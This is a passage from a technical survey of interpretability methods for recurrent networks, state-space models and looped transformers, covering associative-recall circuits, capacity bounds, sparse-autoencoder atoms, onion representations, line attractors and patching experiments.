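The sum has only one nonzero term, so the output is exactly 7.

This is a step-shared circuit. At every step, the weights store the current token under the one before it, then look up the current token, wherever the pair and the query occur. Because the rule never changes, the layer stores useless pairs such as "B under 6" along with the facts. If the token after the query were 2, the layer would store 2 under C, and a second query for C would return 7 and 2 together.

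### The same circuit with overlapping vectors

One-hot vectors need one dimension per token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, this circuit's state would have five billion entries. Real models use much shorter vectors, which have to overlap.

To see the effect, store only the three facts and give each token two numbers. Let the keys be A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the values 6 = (1, 0), 3 = (0, 1) and 7 = (0.8, 0.6). The state is the sum of the three value-key products:

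$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1.48 & 0.64 \\ 0.36 & 1.48 \end{pmatrix}$$

No entry of this matrix belongs to a single fact. The query C matches its own key fully, but it also matches A's key by 0.6 and B's by 0.8. The read therefore returns 0.6 times the vector for 6, plus 0.8 times the vector for 3, plus the vector for 7, which comes to (1.4, 1.4). Comparing this with each value's vector gives scores of 1.4 for 6, 1.4 for 3 and 1.96 for 7. The answer is still correctly 7, but its lead over the other values has shrunk from 1 to 0.56.

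A small change in the vectors can make the answer wrong. If the vector for 7 is (0.8, −0.6), the read returns (1.4, 0.2). The scores are then 1.4 for 6, 0.2 for 3 and 1.0 for 7, so the model answers 6.

If we delete the fact about B, the score for 7 rises to 1.48 while 6 stays at 1.4, and the model is right again. A patching experiment would therefore show that B's write affects the answer to a question about C. The effect is real, but it comes from an accidental overlap and would disappear with another choice of tokens. A step-specific circuit found on this prompt could easily include B's write as if it had a role in the algorithm.

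### How many facts fit

Koren and colleagues call the circuit a hash table because it compresses keys into short codes and finds items by comparing codes. The codes come from linear maps that approximately preserve the similarity between vectors. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such maps exist, and the number of dimensions they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

A rough version of their argument shows how large the state must be. Let $N$ be the length of the key codes (the state size per channel), $D$ the length of the embeddings, $N_f$ the number of facts and $V$ the size of the vocabulary.

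1. Two random vectors of length 1 with $D$ entries typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{D}$, in either direction.
2. A wrong fact adds its key's overlap with the query times its value's overlap with the token being scored. This is about $1/\sqrt{ND}$.
3. These contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so $N_f$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{N_f/(ND)}$.
4. The right token scores about 1. It has to beat the luckiest of $V$ wrong tokens, whose score is about $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ times the typical noise.

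Recall therefore starts to work reliably when $ND$ exceeds roughly $2 N_f \ln V$, so state size times embedding size must grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Guaranteeing the right answer for every possible list of facts requires a much larger $ND$, because in the worst case the errors don't cancel and $\sqrt{ND}$ must grow at this rate.

Koren and colleagues also prove a lower bound. At a fixed numerical precision, any recurrent model with a fixed-size state needs a state size at least proportional to $N_f \log V$, because each number in the state can hold only a limited amount of information. A better circuit could lower the constant but not change this scaling.

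They predict the probability of a correct answer as

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aN_f + N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The constant $a$ is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for several. For a single query and an embedding size of 64, the formula gives

| State size $N$ | Facts | Vocabulary | Predicted recall |
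|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 44% |
| 8 | 16 | 1,024 | 81% |
| 16 | 16 | 1,024 | 97% |
| 8 | 32 | 1,024 | 44% |
| 8 | 16 | 2,048 | 76% |

Doubling the number of facts does much more damage than doubling the vocabulary.

The measured accuracy of trained one-layer models follows this curve closely. Koren and colleagues used the best of several training runs for each size, so the curve describes what a model can learn rather than the result of a typical run. With vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, the trend was right but 18% to 56% steeper than predicted.

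In models with several layers, accuracy depended on the total state size across layers. One layer with a state size of 12, two layers with 6 each, three with 4 each and four with 3 each all recalled about 38% of the facts in the same test. If each fact is spread across layers, patching one layer's state may remove only part of the fact.

### Checking trained models for the circuit

Finding this circuit in trained weights is difficult because many sets of weights compute the same thing. For example, training could rotate all the embeddings and undo the rotation in the next matrix, which would make the weights look very different. Koren and colleagues therefore examined products of matrices that such rotations leave unchanged, and ran three checks.

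- One product determines which tokens the layer compares, and another determines which tokens reach the output. In a trained linear model, the first linked the current token only with the token before each stored value, and the second passed on only the value. Everything else was close to zero, as the circuit predicts.
- They projected the state back into the vocabulary. The raw state looked like random noise, but the projected table had its large entries where the facts belonged.
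- They removed the convolution. A layer with only a convolution of length 2 and a state update had almost perfect recall, and without the convolution it failed completely. This fits the earlier finding that small Mambas use the convolution to bring a key and its value together.

The evidence is strong for the simplified model trained on this one task. The trained model differs from the hand-built circuit in one detail, which is that the nonzero parts of its products have more complex patterns than a plain copy. Koren and colleagues attribute these patterns to the model selecting keys and values, which would reduce the useless pairs in the state.

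For the full Mamba, with its gate and nonlinear functions, the main evidence is that its accuracy follows the same curve once $a$ is halved. This evidence is weaker because other ways of overlaying items in a fixed state might produce a similar curve. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall of random letter-number pairs also fell as the list got longer. The largest model did best, but among the smaller ones, recall didn't consistently improve with size.

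### The interference wall

A state can fail to keep a few facts even when it has plenty of room for them. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) compares several recurrent layers, each with a state of 1,024 numbers, changing one component at a time. The table shows recall with 32 pairs.

| Layer | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8% | 98.3% |
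| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% |

The convolution made by far the largest difference, but some of the gap comes from training. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, had argued that recurrent models often fail at recall because they are hard to optimize. When Boesch and Wee tuned the learning rate, Gated DeltaNet reached 87.0% without a convolution, while Mamba-2 reached only 17.2%.

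They then gave two-layer models just four pairs, followed by a stretch of distracting tokens and a query. All the recurrent models scored about 2%, which is chance, while an attention model scored 100%. The recurrent models did no better with 64 tokens than with 256.

Boesch and Wee argue that neither capacity nor fading can explain this wall. The Gated DeltaNet with a convolution had stored 32 pairs in the first test, so four should have fitted easily. They make this capacity argument for all the layers, but the others stored 32 pairs much less reliably. Fading should lower scores more over longer distances, but the scores did not change with distance.

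They attribute this to interference during training. The model has to learn to write the pairs and ignore the distractors, but its only training signal is one answer at the end of the text. Until it learns to do so, the distractors overwrite the pairs.

Changing only the training took the same architecture from 2.1% to 100%. The new training varied the distance between the pairs and the query, starting from zero. Success depended heavily on the random seed, and 7 of 10 runs learned the task. These models read the text in both directions. A version that read only forwards succeeded in 5 of 10 runs. At 512 tokens, a schedule that lengthened the distance at a fixed pace failed in all six runs, while one that lengthened it only when the model had kept up succeeded in all six.

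This shows that the architecture can do the task. It is less clear whether overwriting caused the original failure. Training on more answers per text, without varying the distance, worked in only 1 of 10 runs, so a lack of training signal can't be the whole explanation. A direct test would be to delete the distractors' writes in a failing model and check whether the pairs become readable. If they don't, the model never stored them properly.

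The circuits that do form may also work on fewer tokens than they appear to. Boesch and Wee report that language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, trained with varied distances, learned to retrieve pairs made of tokens from the training range but scored at chance on other tokens. A description such as "look up the value under the matching key" would be correct at every time step but wrong for most of the vocabulary.

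### Replacing a single write

Koren and colleagues could decode the state because they knew which facts it should contain, but nobody has such a list for ordinary text. Young's WriteSAE is designed to find the state's contents automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

The dictionary entries, called atoms, usually have the form of vectors. Young gives each one the same form as a Gated DeltaNet write, the product of two vectors:

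$$\text{atom}_i = v_i w_i^\top$$

An atom can therefore replace a write. It also takes only 256 numbers to specify, while an unrestricted matrix of the same size takes 16,384. Young trained the dictionaries on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B, and some atoms had recognizable triggers. One activated on punctuation next to list numbers, and another on pieces of names the text had just introduced.

The main test replaces the model's write at one token with the most active atom and checks whether this disturbs the model's predictions less than deleting the write. The replacement disturbed them less at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions tested across three layers. In a small Mamba-2, which needs atoms of a different form, the figure was 88.1%.

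An atom can disturb the model less than deletion does without reproducing the write it replaces. In layer 9, the median disturbance from the atom was 37% of that from deletion, but in layers 1 and 17 it was more than 70%. The atoms also don't closely resemble the writes they replace. Even in the most similar group, the cosine similarity averages 0.26, so an atom at its best possible scale accounts for only about 7% of the write's squared size. The atoms may capture the part of a write that later layers use, but atoms that hardly resembled any write did nearly as well, at 89.0% against 91.4%, so it's hard to say that the dictionary has identified the model's own writes.

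As a simpler baseline, Young trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the state and reduced its atoms to the product form afterwards. On Gated DeltaNet this did as well as WriteSAE, 91.36% against 91.25%. WriteSAE's special form helped in Mamba-2, where it scored 6.55 percentage points higher than the baseline.

### Predicting what a write does

Young also derives a formula for how an atom added at step $s$ changes the logit of a given token at a later step $t$:

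$$\Delta \text{logit} \approx (\alpha_{s+1} \cdots \alpha_t)\,(w_i^\top q_t)\,(v_i^\top u)$$

An atom's contribution to a token's logit is the fraction of the atom that survives fading, times how well it matches the later query, times how far it points in the token's output direction $u$. If the gate keeps 99% of the state at each of 50 steps, about 61% of the atom survives. With a query match of 0.5 and an output factor of 2, the atom raises the logit by about 0.61.

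This would be close to an ideal explanation of a write, because it uses the same three factors at every step and we can tell from it when a write matters and for which words. It leaves out the delta rule's erasing, which is reasonable only if later keys barely overlap with the atom.

Young reports that the formula predicts the measured changes with a median $R^2$ of 0.98. Young also says the formula has no fitted parameters, but the appendix describes fitting one number for each combination of prompt, atom and output token. That number can account for much of what the three factors are supposed to predict, so the 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems. For output tokens ranked around 50th, $R^2$ falls to about 0.05.

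A harder test used the formula to choose new writes that should make particular words more likely. The logit moved in the right direction in 84.6% of trials, but the predicted and measured sizes of the change correlated at only 0.16. Larger interventions worked better. Young wrote the chosen direction at three consecutive tokens, at three times the size of a normal write, for words the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th. All of these words then appeared in the next 20 tokens, compared with a third before. So one can steer the model through its state, but with writes much stronger than the model's own.

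The method fails in several other settings.

- In the larger Qwen3.5-4B, atoms beat deletion in only 48% of cases, no better than a coin flip. The dictionary rebuilt the state more accurately than the one for the small model, so good reconstruction doesn't ensure useful atoms.
- In RWKV-7, atoms won in 45.3% of cases.
- The logit formula had a negative $R^2$ in both Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, meaning it did worse than always predicting the average. Steering Mamba-2 with it had no effect in 3,600 trials.
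- When Young retrained the dictionary from other random seeds, fewer than 1% of the atoms reappeared.

The last failure matters most for circuit analysis, because a circuit needs nodes that another researcher could find again. An atom that appears in only one training run of the dictionary is a doubtful node, even if replacing a write with it works well.

### Position stored as magnitude

All these methods assume that each item in the state has its own direction. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small networks where this is false. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them in order. There were 30 possible tokens, so a network with a separate direction for each token in each position would need 270.

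The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 neurons, use the same direction for a token in every position and encode the position by magnitude. Suppose the first token has a scale of 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence "b, a, b" then gives the state

$$1 \cdot b + 0.1 \cdot a + 0.01 \cdot b = 1.01\,b + 0.1\,a$$

The largest component is b, so the network outputs b. It receives this output as its next input and subtracts b at scale 1, which leaves $0.1\,a + 0.01\,b$. Now a is largest, and subtracting it leaves $0.01\,b$. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network must peel off each layer to reach the next.

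No weighted sum of the state's entries can recover the second token, just as scaling a number can't isolate its second digit, so no direction in the state represents that token. Probes designed to read the whole sequence at once failed on these networks, while probes that removed the tokens one by one succeeded.

Csordás and colleagues tested the idea by editing one token in the final state and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. They compared three assumptions about how the state stores tokens.

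| Neurons | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each neighbouring pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The larger networks give each position its own directions through their gates. In a network with 1,024 neurons, groups of gates close sharply one after another, freezing a different part of the state at each step. In a network with 64 neurons, all the gates close gradually together, so each new token enters at a smaller scale than the last.

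The last column shows that editing by magnitude also works in the largest networks, although they store positions in separate directions. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the edit can scale each neuron differently and so imitate the gates. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the code the edit was based on.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the onion code as a counterexample to the view that networks represent everything as directions. A later study suggests that magnitude is only part of the code in some networks. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026), Momeni, Fried and colleagues examined an LSTM trained to repeat English words sound by sound. Each sound's contribution shrank with its position, but its direction also turned steadily. When they edited one sound to turn a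 real word into an invented one, the LSTM produced the intended result in 72.3% of cases if the edit included this rotation and 63.1% if it used the original onion formula. Edits that gave each position its own directions never worked. The study examined only one network, so rotation may not be common.

It's unclear whether large language models use such codes. Csordás and colleagues found them only where space was short. An onion code also has to be read from the outside in, which suits repeating a list but not answering questions about any part of a text. Csordás and colleagues suspect that state-space models could also learn these codes, but they didn't test any.

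A layer with a linear update could also store tokens as an onion, with the newest on the outside. If the layer keeps a tenth of its state at each step and writes every token in the same form, the latest token has a scale of 1, the one before it 0.1 and the one before that 0.01. Hidden attention would still give the exact weight of each token in the layer's output, but a later nonlinear layer could use the differences in scale to recover the tokens' order, and a search for one direction per position would miss it.

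## Circuits that change from step to step

LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks, unlike Mamba, have updates that are nonlinear in the state, so a link between two neurons can be strong at one step and absent at the next. A single connection diagram will then be wrong for at least one of the two steps.

### Two neurons in two states

To describe a link that depends on the state, researchers measure how much one neuron's next value changes when another neuron's current value changes slightly. The Jacobian lists these numbers for every pair of neurons:

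$$(J_t)_{ij} = \frac{\partial h_{t,i}}{\partial h_{t-1,j}}$$

Researchers often call them the network's effective connectivity at step $t$. As an example, take two neurons, $p$ and $q$, that keep a running total of the inputs:

$$p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.5\,p_{t-1} - 0.5\,q_{t-1} + 0.5 + 0.5\,x_t\big)$$
$$q_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.5\,q_{t-1} - 0.5\,p_{t-1} + 0.5 - 0.5\,x_t\big)$$

The total is $p - q$. If both neurons start at 0.5, the total is 0, and an input of 0.2 changes $p$ to 0.6 and $q$ to 0.4. The network adds each input without error as long as the total stays between −1 and 1.

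Now compare the states (0.6, 0.4) and (1.4, 0), with no new input. The network reaches the second state if, for example, an input of 1 arrives when the total is 0.8. The two Jacobians are

$$J_{(0.6,\,0.4)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{(1.4,\,0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first state, raising $p$ by 0.1 lowers the next $q$ by 0.05. In the second, the sum inside $q$'s ReLU is −0.2, so $q$ is off and a small change in $p$ has no effect on it, even though the weight from $p$ to $q$ is still −0.5.

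A network that is linear except for a few ReLU neurons has few on-off patterns, so there are few Jacobians to explain. *Uncovering the Functional Roles of Nonlinearity in Memory* (2025) reports that such networks can match fully nonlinear ones on a range of memory tasks, and sometimes do better.

### Following an influence over several steps

Multiplying the Jacobians of successive steps gives the influence across all of those steps. In the state (0.6, 0.4), $p$ affects $q$ two steps later by two routes. One goes through $p$ and contributes $0.5 \times (-0.5)$, and the other goes through $q$ and contributes $-0.5 \times 0.5$, for a sum of −0.5. The product stays the same over any number of steps, so a change in the network's total persists. From (1.4, 0), the effect of $p$ on its own later values halves at each step. The 90 linear maps that Keane computed for ARC's 432-parameter network are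 products of this kind.

Longer paths can reveal structure that isn't visible in single links. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* examines recurrent networks trained to add, subtract, average or multiply their inputs. The weight matrices alone didn't show which inputs fed which outputs, but a measure that adds up paths of every length did.

As with the tanh switch, a product of Jacobians can give the wrong answer when the change is large. Suppose the total starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.4 after inputs of 0.3 and −0.5. Both neurons stay on throughout, and the Jacobians predict that raising the starting total by 0.4, to 1.0, will also raise the final total by 0.4, to 0.8. The true result is 0.65, because the larger total switches $q$ off at the first step. The linear approximation can also miss behaviour that no single state reveals, such as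 chaos or a bifurcation, where a small change in a setting creates or destroys a resting state. *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling* (2023) warns about both.

### Ablating neurons within a time window

Removing a neuron for a whole run can show that it matters, but not when. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, limits each ablation to a window of time steps. These ablations identify which neurons the task depends on at a given time. Jacobians along the network's actual trajectory then show how the effective links between those neurons change. A later version of the paper, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, is from the 2026 ICML conference.

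In the two-neuron network, the effect of ablating $q$ depends on the window. When the total is 0, setting $q$ to zero for one step shifts the total to 0.5, and for two steps to 0.75. When the total is 1, $q$ is already zero, so ablating it changes nothing. The network keeps the wrong total after the window ends, so an error at the end of a run may come from a brief disturbance much earlier.

The workshop version first tests the method on two tasks with known mechanisms.

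- In a ring attractor, neurons arranged in a circle store an angle as a bump of activity. The method recovered the circuits that hold the bump still, move it gradually and make it jump.
- In the other task, the network has to infer the hidden condition behind a sequence of observations. The circuits the method found allowed researchers to decode that condition as well as the full network did, even with added noise.

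The ICML version reports high precision on such tasks and more robust results than choosing neurons by correlation. Precision is the share of selected neurons that belong to the true mechanism. A method with high precision can still miss many of the mechanism's neurons, so for circuit analysis one would also want to know how much of the mechanism it found.

A third task, whose answer is less obvious, uses a memory called a flip-flop, which holds its value until a signal changes it. Here the signal's effect depends on the context. The networks obeyed Dale's law, a biological rule that each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. The method found separate circuits for holding the memory, switching it and responding to the context. Neurons exciting one another dominated the memory circuit, while inhibitory neurons were also involved during switching. When the context changed,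 the memory circuit stayed the same and a separate gating circuit rearranged its links.

So a single description can fit one circuit in a network at every step but not another. The gating circuit could still have a short explanation if someone found the rule for how its links change. In the two-neuron network, the rule is simply that, with no input, the link from $p$ to $q$ exists as long as the total is below 1. A series of effective-connectivity diagrams only provides the data for finding such a rule.

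The ICML version also applies the method to recurrent networks with anatomical constraints, trained on the Allen Institute's recordings of mice performing a visual task. It finds that VIP neurons, a class of inhibitory cells, help process unexpected images, and that their contribution depends on the time step. The experiments suggest that the timing of these cells drives the network's prediction errors, which signal a mismatch between predicted and actual input.

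It remains uncertain whether mice do the same, because a model can reproduce recordings even when its links are wrong. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) showed this using a simulated zebrafish whose true circuit was known. An automated search produced models that predicted the activity of 36 neural units very accurately but had the wrong effective connectivity, and these models failed on a new visual stimulus. When the search was given information about which connections existed, it recovered links with the right signs and about the right strengths.

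That supports using anatomical constraints, but they may not be enough. *FlyHack* (2026) cites work showing that wiring alone often doesn't determine a network's dynamics, and that recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can remove the ambiguity. The VIP result is best treated as a precise hypothesis to test in mice.

### Fixed points and line attractors

An older approach explains a recurrent network by the path its whole state takes. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged, and studying the linearized dynamics around them. To find a fixed point, researchers start from a state the network has visited and adjust it to minimize

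$$\lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

where $F$ is the update and the input is zero. The search works for any network that repeats one update, including looped transformers.

In the two-neuron network, every state with $p + q = 1$ is a fixed point, as long as neither neuron is negative. These states form a line, called a line attractor because the network returns to it from states off the line. From (0.8, 0.4), for example, the network moves to (0.7, 0.3) in one step, and the total $p - q$ stays at 0.4. An input moves the state along the line. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the factors by which it scales changes in particular directions, are 1 along the line and 0 across it. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ corresponds to a memory of roughly $1/|\ln|\lambda||$ steps, so 0.99 gives about 100 steps and 0.5 gives less than two.

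*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) found the same structure in networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. The main example was an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its state, and about 500 fixed points lay along a curve. Words like "great" pushed the state towards one end and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The memory along the curve lasted about 1,000 tokens, longer than the average review of about 175 words.

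Near a fixed point, the lasting effect of a word $x$ after $k$ more steps is approximately

$$\lambda^k\, r\,\big(\ell^\top J^{\mathrm{inp}} x\big)$$

Here $J^{\mathrm{inp}}$ is the Jacobian with respect to the input, which describes how a word immediately changes the state. The vector $\ell$ determines how much of that change counts, $r$ is the direction in which the network stores it, and $\lambda^k$ is the fraction that remains. This explanation is close to step-shared, since the same formula applies to a word anywhere in the review. It also held for several architectures and datasets.

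The approximation has an error of only around 10% for one step, but the errors accumulate over a whole review. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with its linearized version, accuracy was much worse. Yet a linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. A linear mechanism can therefore do most of the task, but linearizing the trained network isn't enough to obtain it.

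The same kind of structure appears in other tasks. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that with $N$ classes of text, the line becomes a shape with $N - 1$ dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* describes a line from "false" to "true" in networks that judge causal relations. All these tasks require the network to accumulate only a few quantities. A language model's state has to carry names, facts and much else, so there is no reason to expect a line to summarize it.

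### How "not" changes the next word's effect

A line attractor that only counts positive and negative words would ignore their order. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that shuffling the words of reviews reduced a network's accuracy by about 4%, so the network must also use word order. They looked for the mechanism in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews.

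They measured how much reading each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian. Words such as "not", "never" and "definitely" changed it a great deal. They push the state off the line, to a region where the next words have different effects. After "not", positive words become more negative and negative words more positive. The state then returns to the line over 5 to 10 steps.

Two directions in the state accounted for 96.2% of the variation in these pushes. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed both directions from the state at every step, the network could no longer handle words like "not", but it still added up positive and negative words. They then described the changing links with a single formula:

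$$J^{\mathrm{inp}}(h) \approx J^{\mathrm{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big((h - h^*)^\top m_i\big)\, A_i$$

The first term is the input Jacobian at a point $h^*$ on the line. Each further term is a fixed matrix $A_i$ scaled by how far the state has moved off the line in one direction, $m_i$. One such term captured 83% of the variation in the input Jacobian across all the modifying words, two captured 96%, and three 98%.

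For step-shared explanations, this result matters more than the line itself. The effective links differ from step to step, but one short rule uses the state to predict nearly all the differences. The rule also explained an effect the researchers hadn't looked for, in which the opening words of a review get extra weight because the GRU's learned starting state lies far off the line and acts like the word "extremely". Removing this effect made the network misclassify 68 more test reviews, while removing two random directions made no difference.

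Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also built the mechanism into a simple word-counting model. This raised the model's accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, close to the GRU's 95.84%. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the two models make the same mistakes. On IMDB film reviews, the GRU was only 0.16 percentage points better than plain word counting, so there was almost no difference for the mechanism to explain.

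### Switching between linear descriptions

If a single linearization drifts from the network's actual states, a researcher can use several and switch between them, but it is hard to know which fixed point to use at each step. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) trains a second network to choose the fixed point based on the current state. It trains the two networks together and penalizes any difference between the linear description and the recurrent network's actual states.

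On a task that required remembering three bits, the combined system learned eight fixed points, one for each combination of bits. When the linear description ran through whole sequences on its own states, it made much less error than the standard method did when predicting one step at a time. In a model of recordings from a monkey reaching for targets, it learned the same linear system for every step of every trial.

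But the training can change the network it is meant to explain. In the three-bit task, the recurrent network's fixed points differed from those of a network trained in the usual way. Smith and colleagues see this as a possible benefit, since it favours networks that are easier to describe. If the goal is to understand an existing network, though, the explanation may apply only to the network trained to replace it.

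### Named parts or trajectories

The two-neuron network can be explained both as a circuit, in which each neuron excites itself and inhibits the other, and as a dynamical system, in which inputs move the network along a line of resting states.

If all four recurrent weights shrink by 2%, from 0.5 to 0.49 in size, the eigenvalue along the line falls to 0.98, and only 13% of a total is left after 100 steps. The dynamical account makes this failure obvious, but the circuit diagram has the same arrows as before. Deleting only the link from $p$ to $q$, with the other weights at their original values, makes the network drift to $p = 0$ and $q = 1$ whatever total it held. Someone who knew the old trajectories but not the connections couldn't have predicted this drift.

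Those who regard the trajectory as the mechanism would reply that the connections are incidental. A single linear neuron with the update $d_t = d_{t-1} + x_t$ keeps the same totals without any inhibition, so the two networks have the line in common. Maheswaranathan and colleagues interpret the whole state because most single units in an LSTM have no clear meaning, and in earlier research the units with clear meanings weren't more important than the others. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, similarly treat the computation as the change in the state's geometry over time.

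Those who want to identify a circuit's parts can reply that describing its trajectories may suggest the wrong mechanism. A good test is the task in which a network receives two streams of evidence, "motion" and "colour", and a context signal specifying which one to add up. Smith and colleagues found two line attractors, one for each context. In each context, the vector $\ell$ overlaps with the relevant stream and is nearly at right angles to the irrelevant one, so the irrelevant evidence enters the state but doesn't accumulate.

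*Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* fits a small circuit of interacting variables to the activity of neurons in networks trained on a similar task, and finds instead that the context inhibits the representation of the irrelevant stream. Changing the networks' activity and connections based on this circuit changed their behaviour as predicted. The same approach found similar suppression in recordings from monkeys, where earlier correlation-based analyses had not.

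Both accounts may be right about their own networks, but they predict different things for any one network. If the context inhibits the irrelevant stream, that stream should leave a weaker trace in the state than it does when it is relevant. If the network just does not accumulate the irrelevant stream, the trace should be about equally strong in both cases.

Hu and colleagues consider circuits and trajectories compatible descriptions at different scales. That seems right when the two agree about what an intervention will do, and an experiment they describe shows how they can complement each other. While mice prepared a movement, researchers briefly silenced the motor area in one half of the brain. The activity moved off its usual path but quickly returned. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. We would expect an attractor to return activity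 to its path, and comparing the two conditions shows that each half can restore the other.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione et al., 2025) connects the path that an artificial recurrent network's state takes to the neurons that move it from one part of the path to the next. The networks switch between several modes of activity, and a small group of "kick neurons" triggers the transitions. Ablating these neurons stops the transitions and changes the stability of the dynamics.

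## When the loop runs through depth instead of time

Like a recurrent network, a looped transformer passes its state through the same weights repeatedly, but it does so through depth instead of time. The output of each pass through its block of layers, or loop, is the input to the next. Attention still connects the tokens, so a researcher can look up and cut each link between two tokens.

### Unrolling in depth

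In the simplest design, the loop is

$$h^{(r+1)} = f(h^{(r)}), \qquad r = 0, \dots, R-1$$

Here $h^{(r)}$ contains one vector per token after $r$ loops, $f$ is the block, and $R$ is the number of loops. Stacking $R$ copies of the block unrolls the model into an ordinary deep transformer whose weights repeat. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) lists the sizes of two open language models. Ouro-1.4B runs 24 layers four times, so its unrolled graph has 96 layers. Huginn has two layers before the loop, four layers that it can run 32 times, and two layers after the loop, for a total of 132.

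Each copy in depth handles all the tokens, rather than one token as in time. Identifying a node therefore takes both a token position and a loop number, as in "layer 7 at token 12 in loop 3". For a 20-token prompt, Ouro-1.4B has 1,920 such nodes. The number of copies doesn't depend on the length of the input, and in some models the user can add loops after training.

The edges depend on the design. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a version in which each loop has its own cache, so token 12 in loop 3 reads only what earlier tokens stored in loop 3. Information from token 5 can cross to token 12 in any loop, but it can't return to an earlier loop. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) distinguishes "carry" loops such as Ouro's, which pass on only the state, from "re-read" loops such as Huginn's,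 which also receive the original prompt each time. A re-read loop adds an edge from the input to every copy.

A model can repeat layers A and B in the order A, B, A, B or A, A, B, B. Both orders use the same weights and the same number of layer computations, but *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) points out that their computational graphs differ.

### Two readings of the reused weights

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes two ways to understand a looped transformer. It may be "a deeper transformer that happens to reuse weights", in which case a layer's function depends on the depth of its copy, and each copy needs its own explanation. Or it may be "one programme run repeatedly", so that a step-shared circuit for the block could cover every loop.

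The readings predict different things on tasks with known intermediate steps. *Inside the Loop* (2026) argues that when a model has to follow a chain of links, a repeated program should advance by a fixed number of links per loop, while there is no reason to expect this of a deep network. A repeated program should also be able to follow longer chains when it gets more loops, whereas adding copies that were absent in training would have no obvious benefit for a deep network.

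Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained small models on chains of facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must find John Lennon and then his wife. An ordinary transformer has to look up the second fact in its deeper layers, so it can't use that fact if training stored it only in the early layers. A looped transformer can look up both facts in the same layers. When tested on combinations of facts that had appeared only on their own in training, ordinary transformers failed completely, while looped ones learned to answer. Models that ran eight loops in training learned chains of up to 16 facts, and with extra loops at test time they handled chains of up to 24.

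These results favour the repeated program, except that the models became less confident in the right answer beyond a certain number of loops. Kohli and colleagues call this overthinking, and it would not happen if the program kept its result after finishing.

### Patching by token and loop

To find where a looped model uses the intermediate fact, Kohli and colleagues corrupted the first half of the chain, then restored the state at one token after one layer of one loop. In a model with two loops of four layers, restoring the state after any layer of the first loop helped recover the final answer. The second loop can then look up the second fact. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, given facts it had never combined, computed the intermediate name only around its seventh layer, too late to use it.

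The same method showed that models trained on an earlier dataset were predicting the answer from the end of the chain without following the rest. These models had trained on chains of up to 40 facts and seemed to solve chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues took a chain of 60 and replaced the state at every combination of token, loop and layer, one at a time, with the state from another example. The large effects were concentrated on the last few relations in the chain. The researchers then rebuilt the dataset so that the last relations no longer revealed the answer.

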